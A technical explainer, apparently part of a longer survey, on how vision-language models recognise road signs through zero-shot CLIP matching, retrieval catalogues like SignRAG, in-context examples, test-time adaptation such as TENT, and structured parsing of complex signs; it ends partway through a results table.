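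| Class | Triangle | Red rim | Animal | Digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moose warning (new) | yes: 0.95 | yes: 0.90 | yes: 0.80 | no: 0.95 | 0.650 |
| Slippery road | yes: 0.95 | yes: 0.90 | no: 0.20 | no: 0.95 | 0.162 |
| Speed limit | no: 0.05 | yes: 0.90 | no: 0.20 | yes: 0.05 | 0.0005 |

"Moose warning" gets the highest score, although no training image showed one. But a deer warning fits the same description, so it would get the same score. To separate the two, the developers would have to add a property such as broad antlers and find training images that show it. The formula also treats the properties as independent, but on road signs they often occur together.

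A more recent method was more accurate when it used more properties. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) rebuilds the predictions of the vision-language model CLIP from a vocabulary of named concepts. With 250 concepts, the rebuilt model was right on 55.3% of images from categories used in its training and 56.4% of images from new ones. With all 4,751 concepts, it reached 67.5% and 69.0%, though most of the improvement came with the first 2,000 or so. The similar scores on old and new categories suggest that the descriptions transfer well, but the new categories were new only to the added concept layer. CLIP's own training may well have included them.

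### Comparing pictures with names

CLIP needs no list of properties. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on images from the internet and the captions that came with them. Take an image and *N* captions, the first of which is its own, and let $s_j$ be the similarity between the image and caption *j*. The loss that Zhao and colleagues describe is then

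$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct caption. Training lowers the loss by moving each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions, without a predefined list of classes.

Each similarity *s* is the cosine similarity of an image embedding **u** and a text embedding **v**:

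$$s=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the picture's embedding by the phrase's embedding number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a sign, a developer writes the candidate names, often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a stop sign". CLIP embeds each phrase and chooses the one whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

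Softmax can turn the similarities into shares once they have been divided by the temperature *τ*, a number that CLIP learns in training. Here is a picture of a moose warning with *τ* = 0.01:

| Name | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.01 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moose warning sign | 0.31 | 31 | 98.1% |
| Deer warning sign | 0.27 | 27 | 1.8% |
| Slippery road sign | 0.24 | 24 | 0.1% |

With a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give 34.6%, 33.2% and 32.2%. Changing the temperature changes the shares but not their order. The 98.1% comes mostly from dividing by a small temperature, since the top two similarities differ by only 0.04.

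Developers can add names to the list, but CLIP still has to choose from it. If the picture showed a reindeer warning and produced these same similarities, CLIP would call it a moose warning with 98.1% confidence, just as a closed-set classifier might. Suppose a developer then adds "reindeer warning sign" and its similarity is 0.33. CLIP would now give the new name 87.9% and "moose" 11.9%, without any change to its weights. Zhu and Sidhu's SignRAG extends its list in a similar way, through a catalogue of designs.

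### How well this works on road signs

Zhao and colleagues gave three vision-language models the names of all 454 TS-1M categories without training them on road signs. In a second run, they added written descriptions of where each sign stands and what rule it conveys. The last column gives the models' accuracy after training on TS-1M, with names only.

| Model | Names only | Names and descriptions | Names only, after training |
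|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.6% | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| LLaVA | 10.6% | 17.2% | 94.1% |
| BLIP | 14.3% | 17.5% | 94.5% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time, so CLIP did 30 times better than chance and BLIP did 65 times better. Both models still got at least 85% of the signs wrong when given only the signs' names.

A model can score low on naming signs even when its image encoder distinguishes them. For LLaVA, Zhao and colleagues kept the image encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the small component that connects them. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 94.1%, so the image encoder must already have been producing features that distinguish most of the categories. LLaVA lacked the link from those features to the right names. The 10.6% score may also be slightly too low, because software compares LLaVA's written answer with the official category name and could count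 a correct answer as an error if it is worded differently.

The scores after training don't measure how well a model names new signs, because by then it has had labelled examples of every category. They may also not hold when the same categories are given new names. When Zhao and colleagues added the descriptions to the names, the trained CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4%, evidently because it had been trained with the short names. A version trained with the descriptions reached 95.8% when tested with them.

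All three models are old (2021 to 2023) and fairly small; the largest, LLaVA, has about 7 billion weights. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, also without training them for the task. Their images show 232 kinds of road feature, from lane markings to weather, with ten images of each. On the 27 kinds of sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o included the correct label in its answer for 74% of the images. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 57% for the smaller Molmo-72B.

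These results look far better than TS-1M's, but the test was easier. The models chose among far fewer signs and could give several labels for one picture without losing points for wrong ones. The test used only 270 sign images, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance.

The instructions also made a large difference. When Ünal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a plain list of all 232 labels, it found 40% of the features. With the best instructions, it found 73%. These split the labels among five requests, one of them for signs, and told the model what visual evidence to check before answering. They used about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per image, compared with about 1,400 for the plain list. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the type of street first and then consider only labels that suit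 that type, the score fell to 22%, because an error in the first step ruled out the right answer in the second.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a system that works alone in a car, but useful for checking routes in advance with human oversight. The four models came out in 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models released in 2026 can do.

### Are "zero-shot" categories really new?

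Zero-shot recognition means naming a category without labelled examples for that task. But pretraining, the earlier and more general training on web data, may have included many pictures of that category. A photograph of a stop sign with the caption "stop sign" works much like a labelled example, even if nobody intended it as one.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this matters. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five public pretraining collections. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

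$$\text{accuracy}(c)\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10}(\text{number of images of }c)$$

Each tenfold increase in images therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If *β* were 10 points, going from 100 to 1,000 images of a sign would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take another 9,000 images.

Models might score well on common concepts because the pretraining data contain near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably overall, but models still did better on more common concepts. The same pattern held for models trained entirely on artificial images with a different mix of concepts. Near-copies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, although the study didn't vary the number of images of one concept while keeping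 everything else the same.

Models do worst on rare concepts, and more than two-thirds of the concepts studied hardly appeared in the pretraining data. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 new test images of 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On these images, 40 CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate than on ImageNet, a standard collection of images of everyday objects. The gap narrowed among the more capable models, where each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

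Later researchers found support for the trend but disputed how much it limits a model. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that two open versions of CLIP generally did better on groups of concepts that captions mention often and worse on groups such as textures. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2024 study, tested CLIP on photographs of objects that each appeared in the pretraining data but never all together. CLIP matched captions to these photographs about as well as it did for familiar combinations, and did only slightly worse in the other direction. They predicted its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts. For one object with 10,000 images and another with 100, that mean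 is 1,000, so the rarer object lowers it sharply.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. It tested CLIP on artificial images of an object together with other things, and compared accuracy with how often the pretraining captions mention them together, relative to how common each is separately. The correlation was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18%. The two results may be compatible, because the tests differ in difficulty. In their main results, Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs and accepted an answer if the correct match was among the model's first ten. CLIP could pass that test and still fail to rank the right object first when it appears in an unusual combination.

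None of the 17 image-classification collections in the 2024 study consists of road signs, so we can't use its figures to estimate how many photographs of a sign CLIP needs. The trend also can't be extended to a sign that was absent from training, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A sign introduced after a model's pretraining data were collected would provide a cleaner test. Those data could not include pictures of the sign, though they may include many of its parts. Outsiders cannot count the pretraining images of commercial models such as GPT-4o, and a correct answer could come from a description, from familiar parts or from earlier pictures of the same sign.

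### Naming a sign and knowing what it requires

A sign's correct name doesn't determine what the driver must do. A red light has the same name everywhere, but drivers may usually turn right at one in the United States and generally may not in Japan. Signs with the same shape can also have different names. Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, which means "give way" in most other countries.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models apply the right local rule. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use driving scenes from six countries. A model has to work out the country from clues such as number plates and lettering, and some of the wrong answers would be right in another country. On questions about what a scene shows, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored only 2.0% for Japan. Random guessing would score higher,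 so its errors must have been systematic, and the answers it picked were probably ones that fit other countries.

When Ma and colleagues added the relevant rule to the question, InternVL3-8B's Japanese score rose from 17.6% to 95.8%. They also sorted a sample of its errors by hand and attributed 84% of the Japanese errors to missing knowledge of local rules. They conclude that the models often see the sign but don't connect it with the right rule.

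Their own check with the images removed weakens that conclusion somewhat. Across all countries and question types, InternVL3-8B scored 61.0% with the image and no rule, and 65.5% with the rule and no image. The text of a rule is evidently enough to answer many of the questions, so some of the improvement on Japanese signs may not have depended on the picture. With both the image and the rule, the overall score was 77.2%, so the picture still helped.

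A model can also know the rule for a sign from text and still fail to recognise the sign beside the road. For *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) wrote questions based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., and made simulated scenes with 220 types of sign. Models did well on basic traffic rules but were weak on variations of signs, numbers and complicated right-of-way cases. Wei and colleagues note that the models' web training data may have included the handbooks. A model can therefore answer a written question about a sign correctly from memorised text.

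## Can a model use new information at inference without being retrained?

A deployed model can get new information about signs in three ways. A developer can add text or pictures to the model's input alongside the image of the sign, or store the information in an external catalogue that the system searches for each sign. Software can also adjust part of the model using images received while driving.

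| Route | What changes | Weights | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Examples, descriptions or rules in the input | Fixed | As long as they stay in the input |
| Catalogue | Entries that the system can look up | Fixed | Until someone edits the catalogue |
| Adaptation | Internal statistics and, usually, some weights | Partly change | Until a reset |

### Examples and rules in the input

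In-context learning means using examples or instructions in the input to do a new task with unchanged weights. Multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, can do this because of their attention layers. The model first divides the input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each list by three fixed sets of weights, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. It then mixes the values by a standard formula, which Zhao and colleagues write as

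$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. When a token's key matches a query well, the softmax gives that token a large share, and its value contributes more to the output. The weights never change, but the shares depend on everything in the input. Adding an example adds new keys and values, which changes the numbers the model uses to compute its answer. Words planted in the scene can change the answer in the same way.

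Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested what examples change. One of their tasks asks for the shape of a road sign. Some pictures show ordinary signs, and in others the sign has an altered shape, such as a stop sign in the form of a diamond. A model can answer by recognising the stop sign and recalling that stop signs are octagonal, or by examining the outline. The researchers describe the effect of a set of examples *D* as a shift between such methods *s*:

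$$P(A\mid x,D)=\sum_{s}P(A\mid x,s)\,P(s\mid x,D)$$

Here *x* is the image with its question and *A* is an answer. Suppose recall always gives "octagon" and examining the outline gives "diamond" 90% of the time. A model that examines the outline in 30% of cases will answer "diamond" 27% of the time. If examples raise that rate to 80%, the model will answer "diamond" 72% of the time.

The researchers gave Qwen3-VL models 16 example signs with their shapes. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the models' accuracy on new signs.

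| Size of model | Signs with altered shapes | Ordinary signs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | +2.3 | +8.8 |
| 8 billion | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| 32 billion | +12.3 | 0.0 |
| 235 billion | +15.6 | +0.2 |

In the two larger models, almost all of the gain in accuracy was on altered signs. If the examples had only taught the models how to phrase an answer, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both kinds of sign. Attention also shifted from the parts of the image that suggest the usual answer towards the parts that show the right one.

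Examples helped much less when the models lacked the ability being tested. When Wang, Wu and colleagues asked the models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes in a picture, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, such as 10 and 15. Examples can thus direct a model to a skill it already has, but a few examples do not reliably give it a new one. They also take up memory and slow the answer down.

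Models make better use of written examples than of pictures. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B puzzles whose rule it had to infer from solved examples, such as the arithmetic operation that links two coloured numbers. The model was right almost every time when the examples were in text. When they were pictures, it scored 78.3% with a question that hinted at the rule and 44.8% with a general instruction to follow the examples. Training on 23,578 exercises with unstated rules raised its average over 11 picture tasks from 62.3% to 77.4%. On five of those tasks, the trained model matched Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5 (76.2% against 76.1%). Such training changes the weights before deployment, but the model can then pick up new rules from its input without further weight changes. However, in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*,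 Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) found that training a model to follow instructions can reduce its reliance on examples.

#### Sign recognition with written descriptions

Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition*, applied the idea to road signs. They had GPT-4o describe the shape, colour and composition of the official drawing of each sign type in one sentence, such as "a circular, red sign with a horizontal white bar across the center". They then gave GPT-4o the image of a real sign and the descriptions of all the types in that test. Although the method is called "few-shot", the model received no labelled photographs of signs.

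| Test images | Number of images | Types of sign | Image only | Image and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GTSRB) | 100 | 43 | 88% | 89% |
| Belgium | 125 | 62 | 79% | 91% |
| Sapporo, Japan | 68 | 18 | 46% | 82% |
| Yokohama, Japan | 33 | 13 | 65% | 93% |

The descriptions helped most with Japanese signs and hardly at all with German ones, where GPT-4o got only one more image right. It may have learned German signs from its web training data, since GTSRB has long been a standard test. The tests were small, so the margin of error by Hoeffding's inequality is about 16 percentage points for Sapporo and 24 for Yokohama. The gain in Sapporo, about 25 more correct images out of 68, is still too large to put down to chance.

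The cause of the gain is less clear, because the descriptions also gave the model the set of possible sign types, while in the comparison it had only the image. A plain list of names might have produced part of the gain. Gan and colleagues do show that the details matter in at least one case. GPT-4o's description of a Japanese sign with arrows pointing ahead and left mentioned only the arrow ahead, and the model then confused the sign with a similar one. After someone corrected the description, it gave the right answer.

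### Why correct text can lower accuracy

Added text can also do harm. The CLIP model that Zhao and colleagues had trained on sign names became much less accurate when they added descriptions of each sign's usual scene and its rule. They also tested the two descriptions separately, with these results for CLIP:

| Text for each sign type | No training on signs | Trained with names only | Trained with descriptions |
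|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 6.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| Name and scene | 8.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Name and rule | 8.5% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Name, scene and rule | 9.7% | 67.4% | 95.8% |

In the middle column, every correct addition made the model worse. Training had moved the embedding of each sign image towards the embedding of a short phrase, "a photo of a" followed by the sign's name. A longer text has a different embedding, and the model wasn't trained to place the images near it.

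A simplified calculation shows how this can reverse an answer. Suppose the similarity between an image and a text is proportional to the sum of one part due to the name and another due to the description, and that the picture shows a 30 limit:

| Sign type | Part due to name | Part due to description | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Speed limit 40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

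With names alone, the model correctly chooses 30. Adding the descriptions makes it choose 40, even though both descriptions are true. Training adjusted the numbers in the first column but not those in the second, which are by-products of the wording. A real text encoder has the same weakness, although it does not simply add the parts.

The type of error fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also report recall averaged over sign types, which counts rare and common types equally. It fell from 90.4% to 77.5%, while accuracy over all images fell much further, from 95.5% to 67.4%. Recall must therefore have fallen more for common sign types than for rare ones. Speed limits are likely candidates because they are common and have nearly identical rules, but confusion among other common signs would produce the same pattern.

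The untrained CLIP had no close match between sign images and short names for added text to disrupt, so even loosely related text could help a little. LLaVA trained with names only lost less than CLIP, falling from 94.1% to 83.7%. When trained with descriptions, it reached 97.0%, the best result in the experiment. So descriptions are useful if the model has learned to use them. A developer who adds text to a model already in use has to test the new combination, even if the text is correct.

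### Looking signs up in a catalogue

A prompt that describes every possible sign gets very long. Ohio's official manual alone contains 303 designs for regulatory signs, which tell drivers what they must or must not do. Zhu and Sidhu's SignRAG keeps the prompt short by retrieving a few likely designs and describing only those in it. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to a language model's input.

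The developers build the catalogue in advance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a description of each of the 303 designs, using placeholders for details that vary, such as "two-digit number" for the 50 on a speed limit sign. An OpenAI embedding model converts each description into a list of 3,072 numbers, which the system stores with the sign's official code.

When a photograph arrives, Gemini describes the sign in the same way and the embedding model converts the description into numbers. The system retrieves the five catalogue entries with the most similar embeddings. A language model receives the description of the photographed sign, along with the descriptions and codes of the five candidates, and chooses one code, such as R2-1 for a speed-limit sign.

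This last step uses only text, so the language model cannot recover a detail that the first description left out. The code R2-1 also doesn't include the number on the sign, so a car would need another component to read whether the limit is 25 or 55.

Zhu and Sidhu ran each test five times and averaged the results:

| | 303 reference designs | 181 signs on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Closest catalogue entry is correct | 88.7% | 63.4% |
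| Correct entry is among the five | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| Final choice is correct | 95.6% | 82.5% |

The developers built the catalogue from these same reference designs, so that test mainly shows whether Gemini describes the same clean drawing consistently and whether the language model can tell similar descriptions apart. It gives little evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar photographs.

The road test is more informative. Its photographs come from a camera on a vehicle driven over 72 miles of public roads in Ohio. On average, the right entry was missing from the five candidates for 3.5% of the signs. For another 14%, it was among the candidates but the language model chose a different one. So about four-fifths of the errors arose after a successful search, either because the model chose badly or because the description lacked the detail needed to choose well. With 181 signs, Hoeffding's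 inequality gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if the signs are independent. The signs also belong to only 20 of the 303 types, so the result doesn't show how well the system reads the other 283 on the road.

#### What the comparison with direct prompting measures

Zhu and Sidhu also gave the 303 reference pictures directly to Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model, without the catalogue. Both models scored below 10%. Zhu and Sidhu conclude that a task with this many classes needs retrieval.

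The low scores may have more to do with memory than with vision. SignRAG answers with an official code taken from its catalogue. If the direct test required codes too, a model could recognise a "no left turn" sign and still fail because it didn't remember the code. In Gan and colleagues' test, the older GPT-4o identified 88% of German signs from the image alone, so newer models are unlikely to have misread nine in ten clean drawings. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by accepting ordinary names as answers, or by putting the full list of names and codes in the prompt. Without such a test, the comparison shows that a catalogue supplies information the models lacked, but not that they saw the signs poorly.

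#### Delay and signs outside the catalogue

SignRAG averaged 3.99 seconds per image over 100 trials. Writing the description took 2.48 seconds, searching the database took 0.67 and choosing among the candidates took 0.83. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 62 metres in that total time. The slowest trial took 32.06 seconds, or about 500 metres at that speed. Zhu and Sidhu consider the system impractical for live driving, partly because it depends on models in the cloud, and suggest using it to process recorded images instead. A road authority could check its signs that way, and a mapping company could add new signs to a map that cars download later.

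The catalogue also offers a way to reject pictures of anything it doesn't cover. The system measures the straight-line (L2) distance between two embeddings **u** and **v**. If both have length 1, this distance follows directly from their cosine similarity *s*:

$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert=\sqrt{2-2s}$$

A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, and a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.89. Zhu and Sidhu compared regulatory signs with pictures outside the catalogue's scope, including warning signs, direction signs and advertisements. The out-of-scope pictures were clearly farther from the retrieved entries, so the system could discard any picture beyond a cutoff distance before the final step. Zhu and Sidhu did not choose a cutoff or report how many signs it would wrongly accept or reject. A new regulatory sign that closely resembles an old one would be harder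 to reject than an advertisement, because its description would be close to an existing entry.

### Adapting the model to the images it receives

Prompts and catalogues provide facts about signs. Test-time adaptation deals with changed conditions such as fog. Most current methods build on TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. TENT uses the model's own certainty in place of labels. It measures certainty by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all of the softmax share and high when the shares are even:

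$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

In the first section's example, the model's prediction for the clear stop sign has shares of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, which give an entropy of 0.13. If fog changed the shares to 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy would be 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so they adjust the model to lower the entropy of its predictions.

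TENT makes these adjustments in the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Such a layer transforms each feature *x* in two steps:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\bar{x}+\beta$$

In ordinary inference, the mean *μ* and spread *σ* come from the training images. Fog washes out an image, which shifts the features away from those values. TENT replaces *μ* and *σ* with the mean and spread of the current batch of images. After the model has labelled the batch, TENT computes how the entropy depends on *γ* and *β* and adjusts both slightly to lower it. The new values take effect with the next batch. *γ* and *β* make up less than 1% of the model's weights.

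Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested TENT on small pictures of ten kinds of object, artificially distorted in 15 ways at five strengths each. TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points across these 75 conditions. At the greatest strength, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. Replacing *μ* and *σ* without changing any weights gave 79.6%, so most of the gain at that strength came from this simpler step.

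TENT improved accuracy on average but lowered it in six conditions, including the lightest fog and three levels of added brightness. The unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time in all six. In most places, cars drive through slight haze and bright sunshine far more often than dense fog, so an average that counts every condition equally probably overstates the benefit on the road. The gain for weather was also only 5.1 points, compared with 28.0 for image noise.

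#### How adaptation fails

Lower entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. Doubling the scores 6.0, 2.0 and 1.0 from the first section raises the share of "stop" from 97.6% to 99.96% without changing any label. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies this as one of two shortcuts a model can take to lower its entropy. The other is to favour a single class for all images, which is much more dangerous because the model could become certain that every sign is a speed limit.

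Kang and Guo explain this collapse for models like CLIP in *CAMA* (2026). Disturbances such as blur or fog make the embeddings of different images more alike. If they are similar enough, the same class *k* comes first for every image in a batch. The average share of that class, $\bar{p}_k$, then satisfies

$$\bar{p}_k\ge e^{-L}$$

where *L* is the average entropy that TENT tries to lower. The reason is that an image's entropy can never be smaller than −log of its largest share, and here the largest share always belongs to *k*. At an average entropy of 0.5, class *k* must have at least 61% of the total. At 0.1 it must have at least 90%, and at 0.01 at least 99%. The better TENT achieves its goal, the more completely the model labels everything as *k*.

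Kang and Guo saw collapse in nearly all of the seven CLIP-like models they tested. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran an ordinary image classifier through 256 successive batches without a reset and saw none. The two studies used different kinds of model and different image collections, and neither used road signs. Their results are compatible, because this kind of collapse requires the model to rank the same class first for every image in a batch. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, also traces the failure to before adaptation starts. A distribution shift can merge groups of images from different classes, and lowering the entropy then reinforces the wrong grouping.

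Adaptation can also fail without such a collapse if the shift is too large. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate on the photographs rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Road signs add a difficulty that these tests mostly avoid. Guha Majumdar and Saha used batches of 200 varied pictures, but a car approaching a junction may record dozens of frames of one stop sign. Replacing *μ* with the mean of those frames would subtract whatever they have in common, including features that identify a stop sign. If a batch contains only one image, TENT can lower the entropy by assigning all the probability to the class already ranked first, even if that class is wrong.

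Researchers have proposed several safeguards, each with a drawback. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) leaves out images with high entropy, because they produce large and unreliable adjustments. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a similar filter and found that it almost stopped the weights from changing. Accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from replacing *μ* and *σ* alone. Kang and Guo's own method rewards varied labels across a batch and keeps the mix of classes close to an estimate from the first few batches. It was the most accurate in 20 of 21 comparisons. But the estimate then stays fixed, so it would no longer match the signs if a car started on a motorway and then drove into a town.

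*FogTTA* (2026) applies adaptation to an object detector on a vehicle. Its developers train the detector on clear-weather scenes, and it continues to adjust itself as foggy images come in. The system keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the new images, and the teacher's weights follow as a moving average of the student's. With a smoothing factor *α* close to 1, the usual form of such an average is

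$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

A single bad batch therefore changes the teacher very little, but an error that persists through a long stretch of fog would still affect it.

#### Test-time training

During development, test-time training prepares a model to adapt later. Developers train the network jointly on the main task, such as naming signs, and a second task that needs no human labels. For the second task, they might rotate each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to identify the rotation. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), such methods divide the weights into a part that both tasks share and a part specific to the main task. On the road, the system rotates the new foggy images in the same way, continues to train on the second task and updates only the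 shared part.

The free task has to suit the images. A no-entry sign looks the same upside down, so the network cannot distinguish a rotation of 0 degrees from one of 180 and learns nothing useful from trying. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also warn that too much progress on the free task can interfere with the main one. In their comparison on corrupted images of ten kinds of object, test-time training cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.5%, and TENT cut it to 14.3% without special preparation.

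### What changing weights mean for safety approval

TENT and test-time training both compute a loss and adjust weights to lower it, which is how training works. People sometimes describe them as working without retraining because they need no new labels and no engineer. Of these methods, only replacing *μ* and *σ* leaves the learned weights unchanged. Even with that method, the label the model gives a sign can depend on the other images in its batch.

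This complicates safety approval because a test result applies to the weights that produced it. Guha Majumdar and Saha write the weights after batch *t* as

$$\theta_t=\mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1},B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch and $\mathcal{A}$ is the adaptation method. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software will have different weights after driving through different weather. A test before release covers only the starting weights, $\theta_0$. The margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies either, since it holds for a fixed model chosen before the test.

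A developer would therefore have to show that the adaptation method is safe for any plausible sequence of images, including long and repetitive ones. Limiting how far the weights can move and regularly resetting them to the tested version would make this easier. In Kang and Guo's main experiments, the model resets whenever the type of disturbance changes. A car gets no signal that haze has thickened into fog, but their method also outperformed the others when they ran it without resets. After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights from the moment it happened, so the car would have to store them or record every image that had changed them.

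A new prompt or catalogue entry can change a car's behaviour just as much, as the fall from 95.5% to 67.4% shows. But the developer can read the prompt or entry, run all the safety tests with it before release, and send the same version to every car.

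## Can a model work out an unfamiliar combination of symbols and words?

A driver can often work out what an unfamiliar sign means from its parts. For example, a sign might show a lorry in a red ring with a diagonal bar, above a plate with "7–9" and "500 m". A driver who has seen each part on other signs can tell that lorries are prohibited between 7 and 9 in the morning, starting 500 metres ahead. In a model, this ability is called compositional generalisation. Current vision-language models have it to some extent, but they often misread signs with many parts. Further training has helped them a great deal, while longer reasoning at inference does little to correct visual errors.

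### Too many combinations to collect

Suppose a country's signs use 10 kinds of restriction, 8 types of vehicle, 24 periods of the day and 10 distances. The number of possible signs is

$$10\times 8\times 24\times 10=19{,}200$$

If any starting hour could go with any other finishing hour, there would be 24 × 23 = 552 periods and 441,600 signs.

A closed-set classifier would need labelled photographs of each of the 19,200 signs. At 40 photographs per sign, that is 768,000, not far below the 975,000 original images in all of TS-1M. Many of the signs might be found at only one junction, or might not have been put up anywhere yet. ResNet-50's last layer uses 2,049 numbers per class, so it would also grow to about 39 million numbers, more than the rest of the network has.

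The same signs have only 10 + 8 + 24 + 10 = 52 different parts, and 24 well-chosen signs could show each part at least once. A model that reads the parts and combines them correctly could therefore handle thousands of signs after training on a small sample.

A model must also work out how the parts of a sign relate to each other. In *SignReasoner*, Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026) describe a Chinese sign for Zhongshan Road that bans all lorries from 06:00 to 22:00, and only lorries of 1.5 tonnes or more from 22:00 to 06:00. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B read both periods and the weight correctly but merged them into a single rule for lorries of 1.5 tonnes or more. Under that rule, a one-tonne lorry could use the road at noon, which the sign forbids.

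### SignReasoner

Wang, Lin and Zhao, who work at the Chinese technology company Huawei, trained models to break a sign down into units by function. There are four types:

- *Direction* units give routes and destinations.
- *Lane* units state what each lane is for.
- *Notice* units contain general rules and warnings.
- *Construction* units describe roadworks and detours.

Each type has its own attributes. The lorry sign above would become one notice unit with the vehicle type "lorry", the time "07:00–09:00" and the note "500 m ahead". The Zhongshan Road sign needs two notice units, and a sign above a six-lane road needs six lane units. Planning software could compare such a list directly with the car's type, lane and clock.

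The researchers started with two existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Huawei's Pangu-MM-7B, which have about 7 billion weights each. They trained both in two stages on just 726 signs with hand-labelled units.

In the first stage, the model learns to describe each sign in ordinary sentences and then list its units. People supply only the lists, and the model writes the descriptions. After one round of training, the improved model describes all the signs again, and the researchers train the original model on these better descriptions. Two rounds worked best, and a third slightly lowered the score.

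The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces eight answers for each sign, a formula scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The score depends on the tree edit distance *x*, which measures how many insertions, deletions and changes would turn the model's list into the correct one. With the constants that Wang, Lin and Zhao chose, the formula is

$$R=1-\left(0.5\tanh\frac{x}{5}+0.5\right)$$

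A perfect list scores 0.5, one at a distance of 1 scores 0.40, and one at a distance of 5 scores 0.12. A list that software cannot parse scores 0. Lanes must be listed in order from left to right, but notices can come in any order.

#### Scores and typical errors

The TrafficSignEval benchmark has 195 complex signs that were not in the training data. In its captioning test, a person accepts a description only if it gets every element and the sign's function right. In its structure test, software checks the list of units.

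| Model | Captioning | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 48.3% | 38.0% |
| Pangu-MM-7B, untuned | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 65.1% | 52.3% |
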